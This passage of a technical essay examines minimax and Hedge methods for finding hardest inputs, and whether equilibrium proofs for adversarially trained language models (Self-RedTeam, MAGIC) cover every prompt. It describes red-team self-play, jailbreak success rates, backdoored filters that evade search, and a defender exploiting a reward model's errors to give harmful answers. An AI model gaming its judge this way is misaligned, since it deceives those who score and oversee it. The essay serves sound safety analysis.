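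They note that the analogy is flawed because the game draws the trigger at random, whereas nothing would make a trained system's bad inputs random. This makes the defence that relies on learning less reassuring than its theorem suggests, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They think training is unlikely to produce the circuits in their impossibility proof, but find it more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a less formal sense. However, developers can examine the whole training process, including the data, which the defender in the game cannot do.

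## Can the hardest distribution be found, and can a system be trained against it?

If random tests rarely hit a system's bad inputs, its developers can search for such inputs and train on the ones they find. A procedure from game theory alternates these two steps and provably approaches the game value, while also producing a nearly hardest distribution. But it requires finding a worst input in every round, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for large learned systems.

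For some small problems, algebra is enough to find the hardest distribution. In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $B, without knowing how long the season will last. A strategy is judged by the ratio of the amount spent to the least that would have been enough in hindsight. Zhang (2015), in *A Simple and General Problem and its Optimal Randomized Online Algorithm Design*, suggests looking for a strategy whose expected ratio is the same for every input. Take B = 2, and let the skier buy on day 1 with probability 1/3 and on day 2 otherwise. In a one-day season the expected spending is 4/3 against an optimum of 1. In any longer season it is 8/3 against 2, so the ratio is 4/3 either way. An adversary who makes the season one day long with probability 1/3, and very long otherwise, forces an expected ratio of at least 4/3 on any strategy, so the skier's strategy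 and the adversary's distribution are both optimal. Zhang remarks that Yao's principle gives no guidance on finding such a pair.

### Hedge

Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) describes a general method that is essentially their earlier Hedge algorithm, also known as multiplicative weights. Suppose there are N deterministic algorithms and all costs are between 0 and 1.

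1. Give every algorithm a weight of 1.
2. In round t, let R_t be the randomized algorithm that picks each algorithm with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Find an input x_t on which the expected cost of R_t is highest.
4. Multiply the weight of each algorithm a by exp(−η c(a, x_t)), where η is a fixed step size. Costly algorithms lose the most weight.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after T rounds.

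In the locked-box problem, one convenient step size amounts to halving an order's weight for every box it opens. The first six rounds are:

| Round | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 2, 1, 3 | Order 2, 3, 1 | Worst box | Expected openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 3 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 1 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 3 | 2.60 |
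| 5 | 29% | 14% | 57% | 3 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 18% | 9% | 73% | 1 | 2.55 |

The worst box keeps following the pattern 3, 3, 1, so two thirds of the chosen inputs are box 3 and one third are box 1. This is exactly the hardest distribution for this problem. The order 2, 1, 3, which the best randomized algorithm never uses, gradually disappears. The designer's mixture never converges, but its average over many rounds is about 34% for the first order and 66% for the third. This averaged mixture opens at most 2.34 boxes in expectation, compared with a game value of 2.33.

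The general guarantee concerns regret, which is the total cost of R₁, …, R_T on the chosen inputs minus the total cost L of the best single algorithm in hindsight. To bound it, we follow the sum of all the weights. By Hoeffding's inequality, round t multiplies this sum by at most exp(−η c(R_t, x_t) + η²/8). The sum starts at N, and it can't fall below the weight of the best algorithm, which ends at exp(−ηL). Taking logarithms gives:

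**total cost of R₁, …, R_T ≤ L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8**

The step size η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the last two terms equal, so the regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives this bound, and Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper has a slightly weaker constant. Dividing the bound by T gives a regret per round of at most ε = √(ln N / (2T)).

To get from regret to the game value, let R̄ be the randomized algorithm that picks one of R₁, …, R_T uniformly at random, and let D̄ be the uniform distribution over the list x₁, …, x_T. Then:

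**worst-case cost of R̄ ≤ average of c(R_t, x_t) ≤ min over a of c(a, D̄) + ε ≤ game value + ε**

The first inequality holds because x_t is the worst input for R_t, so no single input can have a higher average cost over the rounds than the sequence of x_t. The second is the regret bound, and the third is the easy direction of Yao's principle. R̄ is therefore within ε of the best possible worst-case cost. Since that cost can't be below the game value, D̄ is also within ε of a hardest distribution. ε shrinks to zero as T grows, which is how Freund and Schapire prove von Neumann's theorem.

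### The number of rounds and the worst input

With N algorithms, reaching accuracy ε takes ln N / (2ε²) rounds, regardless of the number of inputs. For a million algorithms and ε = 0.05, that is about 2,800 rounds.

A network with a billion sixteen-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, each a row of the table. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so the same accuracy takes about 2.2 trillion rounds. Each round would also have to update a separate weight for every setting, and the number of settings has nearly five billion digits.

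Step 3 is a separate obstacle. If each x_t is only within δ of the worst, the bound on R̄ rises by δ and the method still works. If the search may miss the worst input by an unknown amount, there is no bound on R̄. The regret bound still holds because it applies to any sequence of inputs, so D̄ still gives a valid lower bound on the game value, though that bound may be very low. A poor search produces low costs for the designer during training and leaves the worst-case cost unknown.

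### Boosting

When the list of inputs is short enough to check one by one, finding the worst input is no longer a problem. Freund and Schapire use this in boosting, which turns a weak learning method into a strong one. They swap the two players' roles, so the weights are now on training examples, and in each round the learning method responds with a classifier.

Suppose that for every weighting of the examples, the method returns a classifier with a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ, where γ is positive. The game value is then at most 1/2 − γ. By Yao's equality, some distribution over classifiers errs with at most that probability on each example. More than half of the classifiers, by weight, are therefore right on each example, so a weighted vote classifies every example correctly. The smallest case has three examples and three classifiers, each wrong on a different example. Any weighting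 gives some example a weight of at most 1/3, so the classifier that is wrong on that example has a weighted error of at most 1/3. Two of the three classifiers are right on each example, so a majority vote makes no mistakes.

To find such a vote, the procedure lowers the weight of the examples that the latest classifier got right, then obtains another classifier. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, the Hedge bound guarantees that 461 rounds are enough for an unweighted vote to work.

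The assumption is strong, since it fails if the training set contains two identical inputs with opposite labels. Putting half the weight on each then gives every classifier an error of exactly 1/2. "Every example" also means only every training example, because those are the columns of the table, so the minimax argument doesn't cover unseen inputs. For those, Freund and Schapire refer to bounds based on the VC dimension, which limit the average error on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

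### Short lists that are nearly as hard

The distribution D̄ that Hedge produces is a list of T inputs, so a fairly short list can be nearly as hard as a hardest distribution. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (Lipton and Young, 1994) proves this directly. If k inputs are drawn from a hardest distribution, the chance that a given algorithm's average cost on them falls below the game value by ε or more is at most exp(−2kε²). This is less than 1/N when k is larger than ln N / (2ε²). The chance that any of the N algorithms gets such a low average is then below 1, so some list of k inputs is hard for all of them.

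Such a list again needs about 2,800 inputs for a million algorithms and ε = 0.05. The formula gives 2.2 trillion inputs for the billion-weight network.

The same argument applies to the designer. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts, a designer who chooses uniformly at random among about 216,000 suitable networks comes within 0.05 of the lowest possible worst-case cost. Lipton and Young point out that without such a result, the randomized algorithms needed for Yao's equality may have exponentially long descriptions.

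Lipton and Young also apply the theorem to yes/no problems on n-bit inputs. Let C be the size of the smallest circuit that is right on every input. If n is large enough and s is at most C/(27n), there is a list of 9·s inputs on which every circuit of size s is wrong at least a sixth of the time. They call these lists anti-checkers.

By the minimax equality, if every distribution had a circuit that did much better than chance, some mixture of circuits would do much better than chance on every input. A majority vote among on the order of n circuits from that mixture would then be right on every input. That vote can be written as a single circuit smaller than C, which is impossible. So if no circuit of a larger size is right on every input, there is a short list of inputs on which every circuit of a smaller size fails often. Any particular list is hard only for circuits up to size s, however,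 because a larger circuit can store its answers.

### When the input-chooser must be efficient

Lipton and Young prove that their lists exist, but the proof doesn't produce them. They show that near-optimal strategies for a huge game can be computed in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a computer could solve quickly if it could correctly guess a short candidate and then instantly check whether it works against all opponents. Real computers can't do either of these things.

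A circuit with an anti-checker (a list of hard inputs) built in can generate hard random inputs with little computation. In Lipton and Young's theorem, a circuit of size s′ generates inputs on which every circuit smaller by a factor of about n/ε² errs with probability close to 1/2 − ε. So the generator is larger than the circuits for which its inputs are shown to be hard, and someone has to find the list before building the generator.

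Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then it is Easy to Find Their Hard Instances*, studied choosers that run in polynomial time. Their main example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. They proved that if P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial-time algorithm A for this problem, an efficient procedure finds formulas on which A errs, for infinitely many input sizes. The idea is to use A in the search for its own mistakes:

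1. First modify A so that it answers "satisfiable" only when it has found a satisfying assignment. It does this by fixing the variables one at a time and asking the original A about each shorter formula.
2. If P ≠ NP, the modified A wrongly rejects some satisfiable formula for infinitely many sizes. The claim "the modified A rejects some satisfiable formula of size n" can itself be written as a formula, F.
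3. Run the modified A on F. If it rejects F although the claim is true, F is an input on which it errs.
4. If it accepts F, the assignment it has found spells out a satisfiable formula that it rejects.

(A wrong rejection by the modified A leads in turn to at most three formulas, one of which the original A gets wrong.)

Here each algorithm has its own efficient source of hard inputs, whereas the hardest distribution in Yao's theorem is a single source that works against all algorithms. The minimax theorem lets one move from the first claim to the second when the players are computationally unlimited, but when they are limited, combining the sources takes extra computation. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma also obtained a single distribution, but sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time.

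The proof depends on the fact that "A makes a mistake" is an instance of the problem that A is supposed to solve. There is no reason to expect this of a filter for harmful requests. With the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, a bad input exists but an efficient searcher does not find it. When the input-chooser has to be efficient, the value of the game may therefore be far below the worst-case cost over all inputs.

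### YaoLearner

Zuzic and colleagues tried to train a network against worst inputs anyway, using a system called YaoLearner. Their main test was AdWords, the advertising-slot problem mentioned earlier. Each slot arrives with a bid from every advertiser, and the algorithm must assign the slot at once without exceeding any advertiser's budget. They measured performance by the competitive ratio, here the revenue divided by the best revenue possible in hindsight. When bids are small compared with budgets, the best ratio any algorithm can guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The MSVV algorithm, named after its four inventors, achieves this by favouring high bids but giving lower priority to advertisers who have spent much of their budget.

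YaoLearner has two networks and a store of hard inputs:

- The algorithm network receives each advertiser's bid, total budget and remaining fraction of budget, and outputs a probability for assigning the slot to each advertiser.
- The adversary network turns random noise into a complete problem with 25 slots and 5 advertisers. It trains to make the algorithm network's ratio as low as possible.
- The store keeps the worst inputs found so far. At each training step, the algorithm network trains on the worst of 100 inputs sampled from it.

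The store helps because the adversary network takes much longer to train than one step of the algorithm network, and it often fails to find a very bad input. Zuzic and colleagues regularly restart the adversary network from random weights and keep the very bad inputs it finds in the store.

They describe the method as loosely following Hedge. The method adjusts one network by gradient descent instead of weighting every possible network, and its search for the worst input is approximate. It also uses the final network, whereas the Hedge guarantee covers the average over all rounds. So none of the bounds above apply, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

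#### Why the hardest distribution isn't enough

For AdWords, theorists already know a hardest distribution. In this triangular distribution, every advertiser bids on the early slots, then advertisers drop out one by one in an order hidden from the algorithm. Four methods earned nearly the same on it, out of a possible 25: YaoLearner averaged 17.15, MSVV 17.16, a network trained directly on known hard distributions 17.14, and a greedy rule that always takes the highest bid 17.12. But the greedy rule isn't optimal in the worst case. On Thick-z, a distribution designed to defeat it, it earned 15.9, against 17.76 for YaoLearner and 18.01 for MSVV, and its ratio there falls to 0.5 as the problem grows.

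Zuzic and colleagues explain this with rock-paper-scissors. Always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who plays the three moves with equal probability, so training against that opponent does not discourage it. A different opponent can then exploit it by playing paper.

The network trained on a fixed mixture of triangular and Thick-z inputs recreates the earlier system that did badly on easy inputs. The earliest inputs in YaoLearner's store are almost random bids, and YaoLearner, MSVV and the greedy rule all did very well on them. The fixed-training network did worse on these early inputs than on the later, harder ones, because the early inputs looked nothing like its training data.

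#### Mixing ordinary and adversarial training

Real advertising data are mostly not adversarial, so Zuzic and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures. The ordinary inputs come from a "power-law" distribution that imitates some features of real advertising markets, with budgets that suit the greedy rule. The average ratios with five advertisers were:

| Method | Power-law | Thick-z |
| --- | --- | --- |
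| Network, power-law inputs only | 0.989 | 0.622 |
| Network, 5% adversarial training | 0.985 | 0.687 |
| Network, 10% adversarial training | 0.984 | 0.708 |
| Network, adversarial training only | 0.878 | 0.714 |
| MSVV | 0.939 | 0.714 |
| Greedy rule | 0.993 | 0.636 |

When 10% of the training was adversarial, the network's ratio fell by only 0.005 on ordinary inputs and rose by 0.086 on Thick-z. The network trained only on adversarial inputs matched MSVV on Thick-z but did considerably worse than MSVV on ordinary inputs, so a network can match the best algorithm on hard inputs without matching it on easy ones.

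However, 0.708 is the network's average ratio on Thick-z, not its worst-case ratio. Even if every bid is 0 or 1, a problem with 25 slots and 5 advertisers has 2¹²⁵ (about 4 × 10³⁷) possible inputs, and Zuzic and colleagues know of no tractable way to certify the worst-case ratio. They therefore estimate it from the hardest inputs that the adversary network found, so the true worst-case ratio can't be higher than their estimate.

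YaoLearner fell further behind MSVV on larger problems. On Thick-z with 25 slots, the size it had trained on, it earned about 1% less than MSVV. With 400 slots and 20 advertisers it earned 6% less, although it still beat the greedy rule by 18%.

#### Ski rental

Zuzic and colleagues also trained a network for ski rental, where a lower ratio is better. As the price of buying grows, the best randomized strategy's ratio approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.582, while the best deterministic strategy's ratio approaches 2. The trained network reached about 1.59 within a few minutes.

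This problem comes much closer to meeting Hedge's requirements. For a given price, an input is just the length of the season, so Zuzic and colleagues didn't need an adversary network. They scaled the length to between 0 and 1 and tried values in steps of 0.01, which finds a nearly worst input in each round. The same search can approximately check the finished strategy. AdWords has no comparable check, so the good results on it are weaker evidence about the worst case.

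In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2021), Du, Huang and Wu used two competing networks for a related problem, in which a seller posts prices to customers who arrive one at a time. They report better results than existing algorithms but acknowledge that deep-learning methods of this kind can't give a formal guarantee. They suggest the learned worst cases could still help a human designer who doesn't know what the hard inputs look like.

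### Searching over programs

More recent work replaces the networks with programs that a language model writes. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, keep one pool of solvers and one pool of instance generators, each of which is a program that defines an input distribution. In each of eight rounds, they:

1. run every solver against every generator to fill in a table of costs,
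2. compute the optimal mixture for each side of this small table, and
3. have the language model search for a new solver that does well against the current mixture of generators, and a new generator that does badly for the current mixture of solvers.

If step 3 always found an exact best response in a finite game, the process would eventually reach the game value, but here the responses are approximate.

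One of Ke and colleagues' tests was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the solver tries to use as few bins as possible. On a difficult benchmark with items in ascending order of size, a solver from the same program search with a fixed training distribution used 40.02% more bins than the reference value, as did two simple textbook rules. Their method reduced this excess to 12.45%. With the same benchmark in random order, the excess fell only from 8.40% to 8.06%. Even on the kind of inputs used for the fixed training, it fell from 1.56% to 1.20%.

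The pools contributed to the improvement. In travelling-salesman problems, Ke and colleagues also tried training only the latest solver and generator against each other. This worked better than fixed training but worse than keeping the earlier programs. Without them, a solver can lose its ability to handle an old weakness, as in rock-paper-scissors when each player responds only to the last move.

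Ke and colleagues measure how close the process is to equilibrium by estimating how much either side could gain from a new program. This measure generally fell over the rounds. But the same search that writes the programs also estimates the gain, so a low value could mean either that few weaknesses remain or that the search has stopped finding them. In some problems, the costs are also uncertain because the reference solutions may not be optimal.

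Several other methods make different choices about what to search for:

- *ACEvo* (2025) also evolves solvers and instance generators against each other as programs written by a language model.
- *MOSAIC* (2026) scores an instance by the ratio between two heuristics' results, so this part of the search doesn't need the optimal solution. It searches for instances that favour each heuristic over the other.
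- *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) fixes one heuristic and uses language models to find instances on which it does badly compared with the optimum.

However a search finds a bad instance, running the heuristic on it and computing the optimum proves that the worst-case ratio is at least as bad as the ratio on that instance. Failing to find a worse instance, even after many searches, does not prove any limit on how bad the ratio can be.

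### A guarantee without an algorithm

We can also prove that a good randomized algorithm exists without finding a hardest distribution. By Yao's equality, it is enough to show that for every input distribution, some algorithm designed for that distribution does well. *Online Algorithms via Minimax and Posterior Matching* (Kesselheim, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) does this for several online problems with one rule. At each step, the algorithm computes what the best solution in hindsight would look like on average, given the inputs so far, and stays as close to that as the problem's constraints allow.

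They illustrate it with a covering problem. There are m sets, elements arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must buy fractions of sets that together cover each new element. It can't sell anything back. Suppose the best solution in hindsight always costs 1. For each set, the algorithm holds a fraction equal to its highest estimate so far of the optimal fraction. The optimal solution covers every new element, so the current estimates do too, and the algorithm never holds less than those estimates.

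An estimate that starts at μ and changes only in response to new information reaches a level λ with probability at most μ/λ, so its expected peak is at most μ + μ ln(1/μ). The starting estimates add up to 1, so the expected total cost for m sets is at most 1 + ln m, or about 7.9 for a thousand sets. Because this bound holds for every input distribution, the minimax theorem implies that some randomized algorithm achieves it on every input without knowing the distribution.

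The same rule gives a ratio of 1 − 1/e for online matching problems in which the algorithm can split each item, which equals MSVV's guarantee for AdWords. Unlike the training experiments, this result covers every input. But Kesselheim and colleagues stress that their method proves only that the algorithm exists and doesn't by itself show how to build it. They point to online learning, where researchers have extracted explicit algorithms from similar proofs.

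## Do equilibrium guarantees for language models cover every prompt?

Two recent papers train a language model against an attacker and prove that, at an equilibrium of the training game, the model responds safely to every prompt. This guarantee applies only to a model that has reached the equilibrium. Neither paper shows that training reaches it, and the trained models still give harmful responses in many tests.

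### The guarantee at a Nash equilibrium

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Self-RedTeam. An attacker writes a prompt, a defender responds, and a reward model (another network) scores the response, giving the defender a reward between −1 and 1. An unsafe response earns −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe response earns 0 or more. The attacker tries to minimize this reward, so the game is zero-sum.

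In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem is that the defender's reward at a Nash equilibrium is at least 0 on every prompt, including those that the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt x₀. An attacker that always sends x₀ would hold the defender to −1.
2. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as that one, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium is −1.
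3. A defender that refuses everything would earn 0 against the same attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition.

If cost is the negative of reward, this is the designer's side of Yao's equality. An optimal strategy's worst-case cost equals the game value, and the refusing defender shows that this value is at most 0.

A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, and it can be part of an equilibrium in this idealised game. Suppose that, for some harmful prompt, no response earns more than a refusal. If the attacker always sends that prompt, the defender can't gain by changing its response, and the attacker can't push the reward below 0 with any other prompt. In training, Liu and colleagues therefore include benign requests and penalise the defender for refusing them.

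In Appendix B.1 of their paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. They treat the additional training goals as limits on the strategies that each player may use. For example, the defender must not refuse benign queries, and the attacker must remain able to write benign prompts. They claim that the theorem applies unchanged to this restricted game.

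But step 3 of the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. The proof would need another permitted defender that is safe on every prompt, one that answers all benign queries safely and never responds unsafely to a harmful one. Such a defender may exist as a mathematical function, but the appendix doesn't show that a network of a given size can compute it. Step 1 has a similar problem, because an attacker that always sends one harmful prompt may not be permitted either.

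### An average over responses

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that the Nash guarantee holds only in expectation. The proof above assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. If the defender samples its responses, the same argument shows only that its average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose that, on some prompt, the defender gives an unsafe response with probability 0.1, earning −1, and a safe response with probability 0.9, earning +0.2. Its average reward is +0.08, so it meets the guarantee even though one response in ten is unsafe.

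If every safe response earns s, an average reward of at least 0 allows unsafe responses with probability up to s/(1 + s). This limit is 1/6 for s = 0.2 and 1/2 for s = 1, so the guarantee gets weaker as the reward model gives helpful answers higher scores.

An equilibrium defender wouldn't give this mixture of responses to a prompt that the attacker sends, because it could gain by dropping the unsafe response. But it can give the mixture on other prompts. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A and the defender refuses, which is its best response. On prompt B, the defender would give the mixture above. The defender can't do better on A, and if the attacker switched to B, the defender's reward would rise from 0 to 0.08. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would respond unsafely to B 10% of the time.

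### A guarantee for each response

Wen and colleagues rule this out with a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. They also assume that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that earns at least 0. They prove that, under these conditions, every response the defender might give earns at least 0.

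The proof takes one prompt at a time. Let M be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can earn. A mixture of responses averages M only if every response in it earns M. The defender responds as well as possible, so every response it might give earns M, which is at least 0 because of the fallback.

The fallback assumption is mild. In Wen and colleagues' training, a refusal earns a reward of 1.5 if the original request was harmful and 0.5 if it was benign, while an unsafe response earns at most −0.5.

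The other assumption contains nearly the whole conclusion. The assumption is that the defender does as well as possible on every prompt, and the conclusion is that, on every prompt, it does at least as well as it would by refusing. The proof doesn't use the attacker, whereas the proof of Self-RedTeam's weaker theorem does. At equilibrium, the attacker can't gain by switching to any other prompt, so no prompt can be worse for the defender than those already in use. In practice, the attacker would have to find the worst prompt, which is also the hard step in Hedge.

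A language model that samples in the ordinary way can't meet the stricter condition exactly. Softmax, the formula that turns its scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so every response, including every unsafe one, has some chance of appearing. The model can still meet an approximate version. If the average reward on a prompt is within δ of M, and every unsafe response earns at least 1 less than M, then the probability of an unsafe response is at most δ. But applying this to all prompts requires a bound δ already known to hold for all of them.

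If the software always picks the most likely token, the model gives only one response to each prompt, so a guarantee about its average response to a prompt is the same as a guarantee about each response. The main safety tests in both papers used this method, although the models sampled their responses during training. The test scores therefore don't measure how often sampling produces rare unsafe responses.

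### Safe according to the reward model

In both theorems, "safe" means that the reward model scores the response at least 0. Suppose it wrongly scores a harmful answer 0.8, as if the answer were safe and helpful. Refusing scores only 0, so if no other response scores higher than 0.8, a defender that optimises perfectly would exploit the error and give the harmful answer.

Measured results also depend on which model judges the responses. Liu and colleagues mainly used a judge called WildGuard, while Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard and counted "controversial" responses as harmful. Both groups tested Self-RedTeam versions of the Qwen2.5 models on the disguised harmful requests in the WildGuardTest benchmark, and both showed the judge only the first 512 tokens of each answer. For the model with 7 billion weights, Liu and colleagues report harmful responses to 17.9% of these requests, and Wen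 and colleagues report 25.5%. For the model with 14 billion weights, the figures are 8.0% and 6.5%. Differences between the tested copies of the models may explain some of the gaps between the two groups' figures.

Liu and colleagues give good reasons to think their improvements aren't just an artefact of the judge. When they trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with WildGuard, the model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard. Improvements also appeared when other judges scored tests with adaptive attackers. These results are evidence that training reduced harmful responses, but a guarantee for every prompt would need a judge that is right about every response.

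### What the training achieved

In Self-RedTeam, a single network alternates between attacking and defending. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using 26,000 starting requests, half harmful and half benign. On 14 benchmarks, they report that attack success fell by up to 95%. That figure comes from plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, the same model's rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. When an automated attacker adapted its requests over several messages, its success rate against three Qwen models fell from 76–88% to 62–80%.

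Wen and colleagues argue that using one network for both roles causes conflicting updates, so MAGIC trains two. They report these rates of harmful responses for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised requests, WildGuardTest | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Disguised requests, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| Attacks over several messages | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

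In the last row, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of ten attempts works. MAGIC clearly improves on the original model, but at the equilibrium in its theorem, the judge would find no harmful responses.

Both groups acknowledge this gap. Liu and colleagues write that reaching an exact equilibrium and zero harmfulness is hard in practice. Wen and colleagues call computing an exact equilibrium "generally intractable" for large language models and instead update the attacker and the defender in turn. The convergence proof for Hedge doesn't cover either procedure.

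Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. They conclude that the game gradually stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. But as with Ke and colleagues' program search, the attacker may simply have stopped finding weaknesses. A different attacker could still find many, as the 85.4% in the table shows.

The benefit of training against a moving opponent varies. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak was 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks and 37.2% after training against a moving opponent with Self-RedTeam. In Wen and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, a defender trained with no attacker had a lower rate on the same benchmark (12.7%) than one trained against a moving attacker with MAGIC (19.8%). However, the defender trained with no attacker answered only 49.6% of benign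 requests that looked harmful, compared with 96.8% for MAGIC.

### When coins help a system that sees its input

The defender in these theorems does not need to randomize, just as an algorithm in the box problem would not need to if it could see where the prize is. The defender sees the prompt before responding, its reward depends only on the prompt and the response, and it may be any function from prompts to responses. One deterministic function can therefore choose the best response to each prompt separately. In Yao's table, this function is a row with the lowest cost in every column, so both sides of the equality equal the largest entry in that row.

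Choosing a system at random can help when the class of systems has no such row. Suppose a small filter can learn to recognise harmful prompt A or harmful prompt B, but not both. Each version always fails on one of the prompts, while a random choice between the two versions fails half the time on each. If the designer has to use one fixed version, this game has no equilibrium, because the attacker sends the prompt that the current version misses, the designer switches to the other version, and the attacker switches too. Real networks have a limited number of weights, so a single network may be unable to reach the equilibrium that a theorem describes.

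The information a system receives also limits the class of policies it can follow. In MAGIC's training, the reward for refusing depends on whether the original request was harmful, but the defender receives only the attacker's rewritten version. If a harmful and a benign request can both lead to the same rewritten prompt, no deterministic function of that prompt makes the right choice in both cases.

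### Randomized image classifiers

The same issue arises with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. The classifier receives the altered input, but the correct label depends on the original.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half of the points are blue and lie at 0, and the other half are red and split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. One classifier labels points to the left of −1/2 red and all others blue. The other labels points to the right of 1/2 red and all others blue. Each classifier is wrong in a quarter of cases without an attacker and in every case with one. Choosing between them at random lowers the error rate under attack to three quarters, because the attacker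 has to guess which way to move a blue point.

This advantage depends on having only those two classifiers. A classifier that always answers "blue" is wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker does. No classifier can guarantee better, because the attacker can move every point to −1/2 or 1/2 so that red and blue are equally common at each place.

With three labels, randomization can help even if the classifier may be any function of the altered image. Suppose there is one picture each of a cat, a dog and a fox, and the attacker can turn any two of them, but not all three, into the same image. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared image a single label, so it can be reliably right about at most one of the three animals. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right at least half the time for each animal, which raises accuracy under attack from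 1/3 to 1/2.

Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, provided both may randomize. This holds even with infinitely many classifiers. An optimal attack distribution always exists, but there may be no best mixture of classifiers, only mixtures that come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. They also show that randomizing doesn't reduce the lowest achievable error when there is no attacker. Their error measure averages the error on the worst alteration of each original image, so a low value doesn't guarantee good performance on every image.

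*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, an earlier paper by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. If both players are deterministic, this game has no equilibrium. The best attack moves images of one class out of the region near the classifier's boundary. The classifier then gains by changing its label for that region, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better against this attacker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their mixture was right 55% of the time under a strong adaptive attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. The theory depends on the penalty, since without it a trivial deterministic equilibrium can exist.

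Another approach replaces the infinite game with a small table. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) fills one with known attacks and defences and solves the resulting game by linear programming. The game's value does not cover attacks outside the table.

More recent work supports a limited role for randomization. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that when people change their own data to get a favourable decision, the best randomized classifier can outperform the best deterministic one. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies learners that face such people one at a time. It proves that for some problems, every randomized learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to the smaller of √(Td) and dΔ, where T is the number of rounds, d measures the complexity of the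 class of classifiers, and Δ is the largest number of changes available to any person. It also gives a learner that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

For image classifiers, *Faults That Fortify* (2026) notes that attacks that account for the randomness can still work, and that too much noise lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Its own method uses randomness only in training, so the finished classifier is deterministic.

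Randomized smoothing uses noise to obtain a proven guarantee. As *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) explains, the smoothed classifier returns the label that an ordinary classifier is most likely to give when random noise is added to the image. If that label is likely enough, no alteration within a certain distance can change the answer. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends this approach to inputs that combine continuous and discrete parts, and illustrates it with a classifier that flags unsafe inputs. These guarantees cover every alteration within a limited range of a given input, but not every input.

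A randomized classifier can also be made deterministic. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) draws several settings of the coins in advance and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. The number of settings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alterations the attacker can make. With high probability, the vote's loss under attack is closely related to that of the original classifier. The vote takes more computation than a single run, so it belongs to a larger class of systems. It is reliable only on inputs where the randomized classifier is right more than half the time, so it wouldn't help with the cat, the dog and the fox.

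## When can success on average be turned into success on every input?

Success on average can be turned into success on every input when the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for a few random inputs. Some problems in algebra have this property, so a program that is right on most inputs is enough to solve them on every input. A similar procedure removes backdoors from certain learned models. For problems without this property, adding random noise can still help certify a model's output in a small region around one input, and a separate checker can confirm individual answers.

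### Correcting a program with its own answers

Sorting is the simplest case. If we shuffle every list before running quicksort on it, the expected number of comparisons no longer depends on the original order, and the sorted result is the same.

Changing the input usually changes the answer, so the procedure also has to undo the change in the answer. Suppose a program P is meant to compute f(x) = ax mod p, the remainder when ax is divided by p, where a is a fixed secret number and p is a prime near one million. P is wrong on 1% of inputs. That average alone doesn't limit how often P fails on any particular x.

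The function is linear, which means that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with all sums taken modulo p. We can therefore find f(x) indirectly:

1. Choose r uniformly at random from 0 to p − 1.
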